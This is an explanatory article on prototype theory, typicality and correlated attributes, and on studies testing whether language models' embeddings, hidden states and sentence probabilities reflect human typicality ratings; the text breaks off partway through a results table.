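# Prototypes, Typicality and Correlated Attributes Inside Language Models

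## What are prototypes, typicality and correlated attributes?

In the psychology of concepts, *typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although they know both are birds. A *prototype* is a summary of the attributes that a category's members usually have (for birds, these include feathers, wings, flight and song), and members resemble it to different degrees. Attributes are *correlated* when they occur together across items more or less often than they would by chance. For example, an animal with feathers is much more likely to have wings than an animal with fur.

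Psychologists developed these ideas in the 1970s to describe how people sort things into categories. Researchers now ask whether the same structure exists inside language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model turns every word it processes into a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers can read and change. They can therefore test whether a model's vectors encode typicality, whether its answers reflect it, and whether the model uses it to produce them. Each question needs its own test because a yes to one does not settle the others.

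### Categories as definitions

Until the 1970s, most work on categories assumed the classical view, in which a category is defined by a short list of attributes and an item belongs if and only if it has all of them. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, traces this view from Plato and Aristotle to experiments in the 1950s, in which people learned categories such as "all red triangles" and experimenters measured how quickly they found the rule. On the classical view, all birds are equally good members of the category "bird". According to Smith and Medin (1981), the view also assumes that the mind keeps one summary description of the whole category, rather than separate descriptions for robins, chickens and a pet canary.

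Everyday categories are hard to define by a set of attributes that every member shares. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things people call by one word need not all have anything in common. They may instead be linked by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family, which he called family resemblance. For example, four items with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE each share an attribute with a neighbour, but no attribute belongs to all four. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) made this idea measurable.

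### Ratings, shared attributes and doubtful members

Researchers first measured typicality with ratings. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that the instances of a category differ in how close they come to its best examples, and she asked people to judge how close. Under the instructions that Rosch and Mervis printed, people imagine a true red, then an orangish red and a purple red, and notice that some reds are redder than others. The instructions also describe a retriever as a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese as less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own. People then rate each item from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). A low number therefore means high typicality, which is easy to get wrong when correlating the ratings with something else.

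People agree closely in these ratings, even about categories whose boundaries they dispute, and the ratings predict much other behaviour. Rosch reviewed the evidence in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). People confirm that a typical member belongs to its category faster than they confirm an atypical one, and they name typical members earlier when listing examples. Typicality also affects which sentences sound natural in English. One can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it sounds wrong to say that a robin is technically a bird. In a sentence about birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence comic. Later researchers digitised ratings of this kind as a benchmark for language models.

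Robins may seem more typical than penguins partly because people see them more often, but frequency doesn't fully explain typicality. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives the example of someone who sees both rugs and tables every day, though only tables are typical furniture. Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of neighbouring categories.

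They tested the first half of this with 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). 400 students listed attributes, with a minute and a half per item and 20 students for each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false of an item and added plainly true ones that students had listed for other items in the category. An attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. The rank correlation between this score and typicality, which would be 1 if the two orderings agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

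In four of the six categories, only one attribute was shared by all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suspected that people feel so sure a category has a definition because they think of its most typical members, which do share many attributes.

A side result is directly relevant to vectors. For five of the categories, fifteen people per category rated the similarity of every pair of items, and a scaling procedure placed the items in a three-dimensional space with similar ones close together. Items with high family resemblance fell near the centre. The rank correlations between an item's family resemblance score and its distance from the centre were between 0.89 and 0.95 in absolute value.

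These results are all correlations in categories that participants already knew, so they don't show what causes what. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings, so that they could control how much the strings had in common. People learned strings more easily, identified them faster and rated them as better examples when the strings shared more with their own category and less with other categories.

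Members of a category vary in how typical they are, but membership itself can also be uncertain. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two separate sessions to say yes or no to 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, report that 17% of all answers in that study went against the majority and 12% changed after a month. In their own version, 60 students in Leuven judged mainly borderline items and, as one would expect from such items, changed more of their answers, about 16% for ordinary categories such as fish and sports. Using a statistical model of the answers,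 they also found that some students switched criteria between sessions. For example, a student might first judge sports by whether they involve competition and later by whether they involve physical effort.

Typicality and category membership are closely related but distinct. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, compared them using McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. Over 482 items, the mean typicality rating and the proportion of yes answers about membership correlated at 0.89, but 36 items departed clearly from this pattern. Whales, porpoises and seals were rated more typical of fish than their proportion of yes answers predicted, and tomatoes and olives were rated less typical of fruit. Typicality ratings seem to depend more on outward resemblance, while membership judgements seem to depend more on knowledge of what a thing really is. A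 language model could match people's judgements of one kind but not the other, so the two need separate tests.

### Four birds

A toy example with four birds shows how the score works, though birds were not among Rosch and Mervis's six categories. In the table, 1 means that the bird has the attribute.

| | Feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Sings | Small | Swims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
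| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Hawk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| *Birds with the attribute* | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

The robin's score is 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15, and the penguin's is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The hawk and the penguin have three attributes each, but the hawk scores higher because three of the birds fly and only one swims. The robin's lead is partly due to its longer list. In the real experiment, typical and atypical items had lists of about equal length, so the correlations there reflect how widely an item's attributes are shared.

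We can also calculate correlations between attributes from the same table. The "flies" column is 1, 1, 1, 0 and the "sings" column is 1, 1, 0, 0, so their correlation coefficient is about 0.58. "Flies" and "swims" are opposite in every row, so their correlation is −1. That figure is an accident of the small sample, and adding a duck as a fifth bird weakens it to about −0.61. "Feathers" has no correlation with anything because all four birds have them, and correlation requires both columns to vary.

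Having feathers can correlate with other attributes only if the animals being compared include some without feathers. Rosch's own example, that wings occur with feathers more than with fur, makes this kind of comparison. Some correlated attributes distinguish a category from its neighbours, while others vary together within it, so a study of a language model has to state which items it used to calculate correlations. Rosch also warned that people may overstate a pattern, treating what is true of most birds as true of all, and that an attribute may make sense only once the category is known. For example, a piano is large for a piece of furniture but small next to a building.

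### Typicality without a stored prototype

Prototype theory explains all this. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006) sets out a version in which the mind compares an item with a stored summary of the category and counts it as a member if the match exceeds some threshold. People waver over items near the threshold, and the further above it an item lies, the more typical it is. The summary need not look like any real member. A summary of apples has to allow for red, green and yellow ones, but an apple with all those colours at once would be unusual. For the four birds, one simple summary is the average of the rows: 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25. This average matches none of the four, since each bird either has a feature or lacks it.

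The main rival, exemplar theory, does not use a summary. Graham and Griffin explain in *5.3 Theories of Concept Representation* that, on this theory, people remember particular examples, compare a new item with each of them, and add up the similarities. Suppose that someone remembers the four birds in the table and that similarity is the number of shared attributes. The robin shares five with itself, five with the sparrow, three with the hawk and two with the penguin, which makes 15. The penguin gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9. These match the family resemblance scores because adding up an item's overlaps with every member gives the same sum as weighting each attribute by the number of members that have it. So as long as similarity is a plain count, we can't tell from typicality scores whether someone stores a prototype or individual birds. The two theories can give different scores when a close match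 counts for disproportionately more than a loose one, as exemplar theorists usually assume.

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether people store a summary of a category or remember particular examples. In a classic study by Posner and Keele, which Lupyan describes, people learned to sort dot patterns made by displacing the dots of a hidden original. They later sorted the original, which they had never seen, better than new distortions. This suggested that they had extracted an average, but exemplar theory also predicts that they would sort the original well, because it resembles many remembered patterns at once. People did slightly better on the distortions they had studied than on the original, and later work also points to memory for particular items. In favour of a summary, Graham and Griffin observe that laboratory subjects usually see a handful of items repeatedly, which encourages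 memorising, and that people learn part of what they know about a category from general statements.

Rosch wrote, "Prototypes do not constitute a theory of representation of categories." According to Hampton, she doubted that the mind uses prototypes to represent concepts. Typicality ratings are facts about people's judgements. They rule out theories that are inconsistent with them, but many theories remain. Graded ratings also do not show that a category lacks a definition. Triangles have a definition, yet Lupyan reports that people rate a triangle with equal sides as more typical than one with three different sides, and are more willing to deny that the uneven one is a "real" triangle.

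The same caution applies to language models. Lupyan's survey in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that they reproduce human-like typicality ratings, although they learn almost entirely from text. A model that does this might store something like an average bird, traces of many sentences about particular birds, or something no psychologist has proposed. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, so we have to look inside the model.

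### Words as vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a vector, the *static embedding*, which is the same wherever the token occurs. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because of its convenient size, has about 50,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a series of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer updates a token's vector with information from the text before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. The token "crane" has the same static embedding in a sentence about a marsh as in one about a building site, but a few layers later its hidden states differ. How close "penguin" is to "bird" in a model therefore depends on the layer and the sentence.

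Closeness here usually means *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Each row of the bird table is a vector with six entries, and the average of the rows is their *centroid*. The cosine between a bird and this centroid is 0.95 for the robin and the sparrow, 0.90 for the hawk and 0.73 for the penguin. The family resemblance scores put the birds in the same order.

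In the table every entry has a meaning; the third, for instance, is flight. The 768 entries of a hidden state mostly have no such reading one by one. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the model stores properties as directions in the space, and a direction may involve all 768 entries at once. The hidden state for "robin" would then be roughly a sum:

h(robin) ≈ v(feathers) + v(lays eggs) + v(flies) + v(sings) + v(small) + everything else

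To find out whether the model represents an animal as flying, a researcher would take the dot product of the animal's hidden state and the "flies" direction and check whether the result is large. To make the model treat a penguin as a flier, the researcher would add that direction to the penguin's hidden state. The hypothesis is a working assumption and may hold for only some attributes.

### What each would look like in vectors

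If a model's birds have prototype structure, the hidden states of typical birds should lie closer to the centroid of the birds than those of atypical birds do, in an order that matches human ratings. The other half of Rosch and Mervis's proposal adds that atypical members should lean towards neighbouring categories, the penguin perhaps towards fish or seals. The prediction fails if distance from the centroid has nothing to do with the ratings. That is what one would expect of a model that merely separated birds from everything else, as a definition does. It also fails if the order turns out to follow how common the words are and typicality adds nothing. (The theory of conceptual spaces makes further claims, about the shape of the region that a category fills.)

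Success would still leave Rosch's question open, because researchers can compute an average for any collection of vectors, even those for unrelated things such as a robin and a tax return. To show that the model uses this average, researchers have to change the relevant part of a hidden state and find that the model then treats birds differently.

Correlated attributes could appear in a model in a weak form or a strong one. In the weak form, the readings for "flies" and "sings" rise and fall together across many birds. Any model that accurately represents which birds fly and sing will show this, even if its directions for the two attributes are at right angles, because the attributes are correlated among the birds themselves. In the strong form, the directions for flying and singing should form an acute angle, and those for attributes that rarely occur together should form an obtuse one.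 Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be notable unless unrelated attributes in the same model have cosines just as high, in which case the prediction has failed.

Overlapping directions should also cause errors that researchers can test for. Suppose that the directions for flying and singing, each of length 1, had a cosine of 0.58, the figure from the four birds. The hidden state of a hawk, with one unit of flying and none of singing, would then have a projection of 0.58 on the singing direction, and a model that relied on this projection should tend to say that hawks sing. If the directions for flying and swimming had a cosine of −1, they would cancel for a duck, which does both. The duck would then be at zero, the same as an animal that does neither, so a model that describes ducks correctly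 cannot be relying on those two directions alone.

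## Do a model's vectors place typical members closer to their category?

If a model's vectors have prototype structure, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. Shani, LeCun and colleagues ran a large test of this prediction in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025; revised version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026). They found that models group words into broadly the same categories as people but barely reflect which members people find typical. A later replication got similar results. However, the weak result for typicality may come from how both studies measured closeness rather than from anything missing in the models.

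### The words and the models

Shani and colleagues digitised the human ratings from three classic studies: 48 items from Rosch's 1973 paper, 552 from a longer set she published in 1975, and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg. Together these make 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. Some items hardly belong to their category, such as the bat, which people rated as a very poor example of a bird.

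The test covered more than 40 models whose vectors anyone can inspect, most with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The majority, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, are *decoders*, which learn to predict the next token and see only the text before it. A few are *encoders*, such as Google's BERT (2018), which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. For comparison, the study also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, and the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with pictures.

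For each item, they took the static embedding and the hidden states at every layer when the item appeared in the sentence "This is a {word}." Many items span several tokens (on average 1.65 per item for BERT and 2.19 for Llama), so they averaged each item's token vectors. They tried eight sentence templates and four ways of combining tokens, and the choice had little effect on how well the vectors recovered categories.

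### Recovering the categories

Shani and colleagues used k-means clustering to test whether the vectors fall into human categories. The procedure starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set K to the number of human categories but gave the procedure no other information about them, and they averaged the results over 100 random starts.

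They compared the clusters with the human categories by *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an item's cluster reveals about its category. Random clusters reveal a little by luck, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, a replication of the study, write it as

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (H − I_chance)

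where I is the mutual information and H is the average number of bits needed to say which cluster an item is in or which category it belongs to, whichever is larger. A score of 1 means that clusters and categories match perfectly, and a score near 0 means that they match no better than chance. Suppose that there are four birds and four fruits, and that the procedure puts one of the birds with the fruits. The mutual information is then 0.55 bits, of which 0.12 is expected by chance, and H is 1 bit, so AMI is about 0.49. A score of around 0.5 can thus mean that most items are in the right group.

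In the study, AMI was about 0.55 at the best layer, and 0.60 for BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters. In English, larger models did no better than smaller ones. Encoders generally did better than decoders, and still did when Shani and colleagues compared model families with closely matched training data.

The results for static embeddings are less consistent. The paper's text gives an AMI of about 0.45, but its detailed table has BERT-large between 0.16 and 0.27 and Llama 3 8B between 0.02 and 0.04. The table also lists negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so some columns may be mislabelled. The replication by Bolik and colleagues is closer to the table's low figures. They tested five sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and got between 0.06 and 0.12 from static embeddings. With hidden states they reached about 0.5,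 and the scores tended to rise from layer to layer. So human categories show up fairly clearly in hidden states but only faintly in the static embeddings of recent models.

### Ordering the members

For typicality, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item and the name of its category, for instance between "robin" and "bird". They then compared these cosines with human ratings using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which ignores the size of the numbers and compares only the two orderings. When there are no ties,

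ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here is how it works for five birds:

| | Human rank | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hawk | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Duck | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Penguin | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The model's ranking matches people's for the penguin but puts the hawk first. With so few birds, a correlation of 0.5 means little, because 27 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high.

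The next table gives the study's correlations for nine of the models. "Best layer" means the layer with the highest AMI, not the one with the highest typicality correlation. "M&G" stands for McCloskey and Glucksberg.

| | Static, Rosch 1973 | Static, Rosch 1975 | Static, M&G | Best layer, Rosch 1973 | Best layer, Rosch 1975 | Best layer, M&G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
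| T5-large | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – | – |
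| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | – | – | – |

BERT-large's correlation of 0.38 comes from the smallest dataset, and its correlations on the other two are lower. The study lists static results for 25 decoders on three datasets, and 59 of those 75 correlations are below 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that one ordering accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. When Rosch and Mervis predicted typicality within a category from people's lists of attributes, they got correlations of at least 0.84.

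Neither size nor architecture explains the pattern well. Llama 3 70B does no better than Gemma 2 9B, and Word2Vec, from 2013, beats every decoder on all three datasets. Encoders don't consistently do better than decoders. RoBERTa-large, an encoder about as big as BERT-large, has static correlations between −0.03 and 0.04. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, the models' vectors still matched typicality poorly.

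The paper's method section describes the cosine between an item and the category's name, but the captions of its results tables describe the cosine between an item and a centroid. The method section is probably right, because it also explains how the researchers obtained vectors for the names. The captions also state that higher human scores mean less typical items, in which case a model whose similarities matched human judgments would have negative correlations. The researchers presumably reversed the ratings before calculating the correlations, since otherwise Word2Vec's correlation of 0.44 would mean that it places atypical members closest to their category.

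### Layers and stages of training

Shani and colleagues report that typicality correlations weaken at the layers that separate categories best. They infer that a model encodes the boundaries between categories and the order of typicality within them at different layers. The drop is large for BERT-large and for CLIP's text encoders, but the decoders are less consistent. Of the 24 decoders with both kinds of result, 16 have a lower correlation at the layer that best separates categories on Rosch's 1973 items, and 15 do on McCloskey and Glucksberg's. On the largest dataset, 13 have a higher correlation at that layer. Many of these changes are small differences between correlations near zero.

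The comparison covers only each model's static embeddings and one layer, which the researchers chose for its AMI. It can't show which layer best reflects typicality, because a layer it left out may reflect it better. A high AMI only requires birds to be closer to one another than to fruit, and that can be true whether the robin or the penguin is in the middle of the birds.

To see when categories appear during training, the researchers examined 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, covering training from about 4 billion to about 2.5 trillion tokens. AMI rose quickly at first and then slowly, fluctuating considerably between versions, while the layer with the highest AMI moved from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. Other measures, such as how evenly the model spread its activity across dimensions, also changed quickly early in training and slowly later. These results concern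 the separation of categories, so they don't show whether a model learns typicality at the same time, later or not at all.

### Compression as an explanation

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between people and models by compression. They score a grouping of the items by

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

where a lower score is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to. For eight items it is 0 bits if all of them are in one group, 1 bit for two groups of four, and 3 bits if each item has its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centroid of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts. With β at 1, the clusters that k-means found in the models' vectors usually scored lower than the human categories did. The authors concluded that models compress meanings aggressively, whereas people keep distinctions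 that are costly by this measure but useful in life.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The distortion of the human categories is also calculated from the model's vectors, so the comparison doesn't measure how people represent anything. K-means also looks for the grouping with the least distortion for a given number of groups, so human categories applied to the same vectors can hardly score better unless their groups are unequal enough in size to reduce the number of bits. The result also depends on the scale of the vectors. If a model's vectors were all twice as long, distortion would count four times as much in the score, although the vectors' directions and relative distances would be the same.

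Using a similar theory, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reached a different conclusion about people in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, which studied how efficiently systems of colour names compress meaning. In their account, human categories are efficient too, and human-like categories can emerge in a model through efficiency, although several leading models settle on simpler systems than people use. Efficiency depends on which distinctions one treats as worth preserving, and Shani and colleagues took these from the models' own geometry.

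### What cosine to a category's name measures

The low typicality correlations need a separate explanation. The vectors may contain little information about typicality, or cosine similarity to a category's name may be a poor way to extract it. A word's vector also reflects how common the word is, what kinds of text it appears in, and its other senses, and cosine mixes these with the attributes of the thing the word refers to. The word "bird" is also more general than the names of particular kinds of bird, and it appears in different sentences.

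A toy example with two entries per vector shows how much the measure matters. Suppose the first entry tracks typicality and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as how often the word appears in children's books.

| | First entry | Second entry | Cosine to "bird" | Cosine to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Robin | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Hawk | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
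| Penguin | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

People would rank the robin first, the hawk second and the penguin last. Cosine to the category name gives the reverse order, a correlation of −1 with people's ranking. Cosine to the centroid of the three birds puts the hawk ahead of the robin but leaves the penguin last, a correlation of 0.5. A readout that used only the first entry of each vector would give the same order as people. All three measures use the same vectors, so the correlation of −1 doesn't mean that the vectors lack information about typicality.

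Another possible problem is that Shani and colleagues seem to have calculated one correlation across all the items of a dataset, not one for each category, which can hide agreement within categories. (The values they mark as significant are about what one would expect for single samples of 48, 552 and 449 items.) Suppose that three vegetables have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to "vegetable", three tools have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to "tool", and people rank the items within each category in the same order. If people rate the best vegetable as highly as the best tool, and likewise for the middle and worst ones, the correlation across all six is only about 0.48.

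The replication by Bolik and colleagues deals with this by calculating a separate correlation for each category. The values for static embeddings were still scattered around zero, so pooling the categories can't be the whole explanation. Crimes stood out, with a strongly negative correlation in many of the models and a strongly positive one in Llama 3.1 8B. Bolik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders would match people better, and found that they did not. But they used the same cosine between item and category name, so their replication shows that the low correlations are repeatable, but not whether the cosine is a good measure.

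### Centroids instead of names

Averaging the members' vectors would be closer to what prototype theory suggests. *An Exploratory Analysis on the Explanatory Potential of Embedding-Based Measures* (2025) describes earlier work by Hollis and Westbury, who used the average vector of a word class, such as nouns or verbs, to assess whether a word belongs to it. But an average that identifies members well might still rank them wrongly by typicality.

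Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, used centroids to measure typicality in 27 categories. For each category, they averaged the members' vectors, measured each member's cosine similarity to that average, and correlated the similarities with human data. They got "comparable results" when they used the vector of the category's name instead of the average, which suggests that replacing names with centroids would not by itself have raised the low correlations much.

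The correlations they found were nevertheless higher than those of most models in the newer study:

| | Mean correlation over 27 categories |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.43 |
| MPNet | 0.42 |
| GloVe | 0.42 |
| Sentence-T5, four sizes | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained further on sentence similarity | 0.27 |
| Word2Vec | 0.22 |
| XLNet | 0.09 |

Earlier studies had found correlations of similar size. Vemuri and colleagues cite a mean of 0.29 for Word2Vec over 16 categories (Heyman and Heyman, 2019) and 0.32 for a BERT-based model on Rosch's 1975 ratings (Bhatia and Richie, 2022). Typicality in models' answers needs a separate test, but *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) describes the correlations in earlier studies of it as only moderate too.

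Developers had trained several of the models that did well, such as MiniLM and MPNet, to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Cosine therefore reflects meaning much more closely in these models than in an ordinary language model. RoBERTa-large is the clearest case because it appears in both studies. The ordinary version had correlations of about zero in the test by Shani and colleagues, while the version with further training on sentences reached 0.27 in the other study. That training may have added information about typicality or made existing information easier to detect with cosine. The comparison is also loose, since the two studies used different categories, human data and ways of extracting vectors.

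Vemuri and colleagues measured typicality by how often people listed an item, rather than by typicality ratings. Their data came from 250 people who each had 30 seconds to list members of a category. Typical items come to mind first, but so do common words, so a model whose vectors reflect word frequency could score well without representing how good an example each item is.

Typicality may also depend partly on how things look, which text describes incompletely. In Vemuri and colleagues' study, vision models on their own did poorly, with mean correlations no higher than 0.15. But combining MiniLM with AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, gave 0.50, compared with 0.43 for MiniLM alone. Some of the gain was guaranteed, because they fitted the combination to the same items on which they scored it, and adding a predictor can't make such a fit worse. CLIP's text vectors, compared with the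 category's name, gave 0.41, about the same as the best text-only models.

A centroid depends on which members a researcher includes, and a few odd ones can pull it away from the typical members. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) found that different models agreed less on distance to a centroid than on any other measure it used. The paper attributes this to two known properties of model vectors. The vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine, and a few "rogue dimensions" have values so large that they dominate any comparison. Both properties would also distort cosine to a category's name. Researchers can reduce these effects by subtracting the average vector of many unrelated words and putting all dimensions on the same scale before they calculate cosines.

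### Reading out graded information

In the toy example, the readout that matched people perfectly used only the relevant entry. Doing the same in a real model requires finding a direction for typicality, for instance by fitting one to human ratings. With thousands of entries per vector, such a fit can reproduce any 48 ratings exactly, even random ones, so the direction would also have to predict typicality in categories left out of the fit. If a direction fitted to birds and fruit also ranked vehicles as people do, that would be good evidence that the low cosines came from the measure.

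Results for attributes suggest that the vectors hold graded information that a cosine with the category's name could miss. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from a language model with examples in its prompt to predict human ratings of how much of an attribute each item has. Across 52 pairs of a category and an attribute, the median correlation with the human ratings was 0.82. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.95, so the predictions fell only a little short of what was possible. The paper also used the same kind of vectors to assign items to categories by comparing each item with a prototype of every category, and about 91% of the assignments were correct with 48 examples in the prompt.

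These ratings measured attributes rather than typicality, and the vectors came from a richer context than "This is a robin." But Rosch and Mervis predicted typicality from attributes by giving more weight to those that many members share. If a model's vectors contain enough of the same attributes, a similar weighted sum could rank the robin as more typical than the penguin, regardless of where the vector for "bird" lies.

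## Do a model's answers show typicality that its vectors do not?

For most of the models that Shani and colleagues tested, cosine similarity correlated with people's typicality ratings at below 0.2. But when researchers ask a chatbot to rate how typical animals or fruits are, its ratings can correlate with people's at about 0.7. The model computes those ratings from its hidden states, so information about typicality must be somewhere inside it.

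One explanation is that cosine similarity misses typicality information that the vectors contain. Another is that the model computes typicality only when a question mentions both the item and the category, in which case the vector for "robin" in a neutral sentence may not contain it. The tasks may also add noise, which would make answers and vectors differ for reasons unrelated to typicality.

### Four kinds of answer

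Researchers can look for typicality in the probability a model gives to "bird" after "A robin is a". They can also ask the model for a typicality rating, ask it to list birds and see which come first, or ask it to choose between a robin and a penguin.

These methods may draw on different information. The probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" depends partly on how often people write that sentence and on what else could come next, such as "small songbird". A rating prompt names both the item and the category, so the model can compare them, and it may also recall text about which birds are typical. When a model lists birds, it starts from the category alone, and each bird it names affects the next. A forced choice supplies the candidates, so the model only has to compare them.

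### The probability of a sentence

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, ran an early test using sentence probabilities. They took 565 items in ten categories from Rosch's 1975 ratings and turned each into a sentence such as "A robin is a bird." For each item, they recorded the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the category name. If a model gave "bird" a probability of 0.05 after "A robin is a" and 0.02 after "A penguin is a", the logarithms would be about −3.0 and −3.9, and the robin would count as more typical. Because they measured only the probability of the category name, an item such as "chicken" got little advantage from being a common word.

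The models tested were GPT, GPT-2, BERT and several relatives of BERT. Their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 and tended to be higher for larger models, except in one family. The models also separated typical from atypical items less sharply than people did.

For comparison, Misra and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. It learns no vectors, and its only information about robins comes from short phrases containing the word. It had the weakest correlation, but several of the neural models were only slightly better. Much of the typicality in those models' probabilities may therefore come from how often people write phrases like "robin is a bird".

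Short phrases can't explain the results of their second test, which used invented properties. People are more willing to conclude that all birds have a property after hearing that robins have it than after hearing that penguins do. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The 5-gram model gave the same score for every item because the item was too far back to fall within its five-word window. The neural models' scores correlated with typicality at between 0.27 and 0.45, and model size made almost no difference. The researchers had already removed the effects of two confounds, which accounted for 43% of the variance in the raw scores. One was the models' tendency to repeat "can dax" whatever the category, and the other was their sensitivity to the words of the first sentence even when those words were scrambled.

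Misra and colleagues concluded that exposure to text alone is not enough to learn typicality, but their test may account for part of the shortfall. Two of the ten categories are furniture and clothing, and few people write "a chair is a furniture". The researchers also seem to have calculated a single correlation across all 565 items, which would be affected by how probable each category name is in general.

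Even so, sentence probabilities can reflect typicality where cosines do not. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) reports that sentence probabilities from large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave correlations of about 0.40 in the 2021 study. Shani and colleagues got correlations of about zero using cosines between the static embeddings of RoBERTa-large.

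The probability also comes from comparing vectors. In GPT-2,

log p(bird) = h · u(bird) − log Σ exp(h · u(w))

where h is the final hidden state after "A robin is a", u(w) is the static embedding of the token w, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Both methods therefore use the static embedding of "bird". Cosine compares it with the static embedding of "robin", while the probability compares it with a hidden state that training has shaped to predict the next word. The better result for probabilities suggests that cosine between static embeddings is a poor measure. However, the words "is a" already prompt the model for a category, so it may also have assembled some of the information in response.

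### Choosing between two examples

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* describes a test with narrower categories. In it, 365 Italian speakers listed kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, fir trees and drinking glasses. The researchers gave each example an availability score, which was higher if more people named it and if they named it earlier. They then put the most and least available examples of each thing into the sentence "X is a type of Y". For glasses, these were a glass tumbler and a shot glass.

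A model's choice was the sentence with the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text's tokens are on average. The next table shows how often the models chose the more available example. Guessing would give 0.50.

| | Gap in availability below 0.2 | Gap from 0.2 to 0.4 | Gap above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
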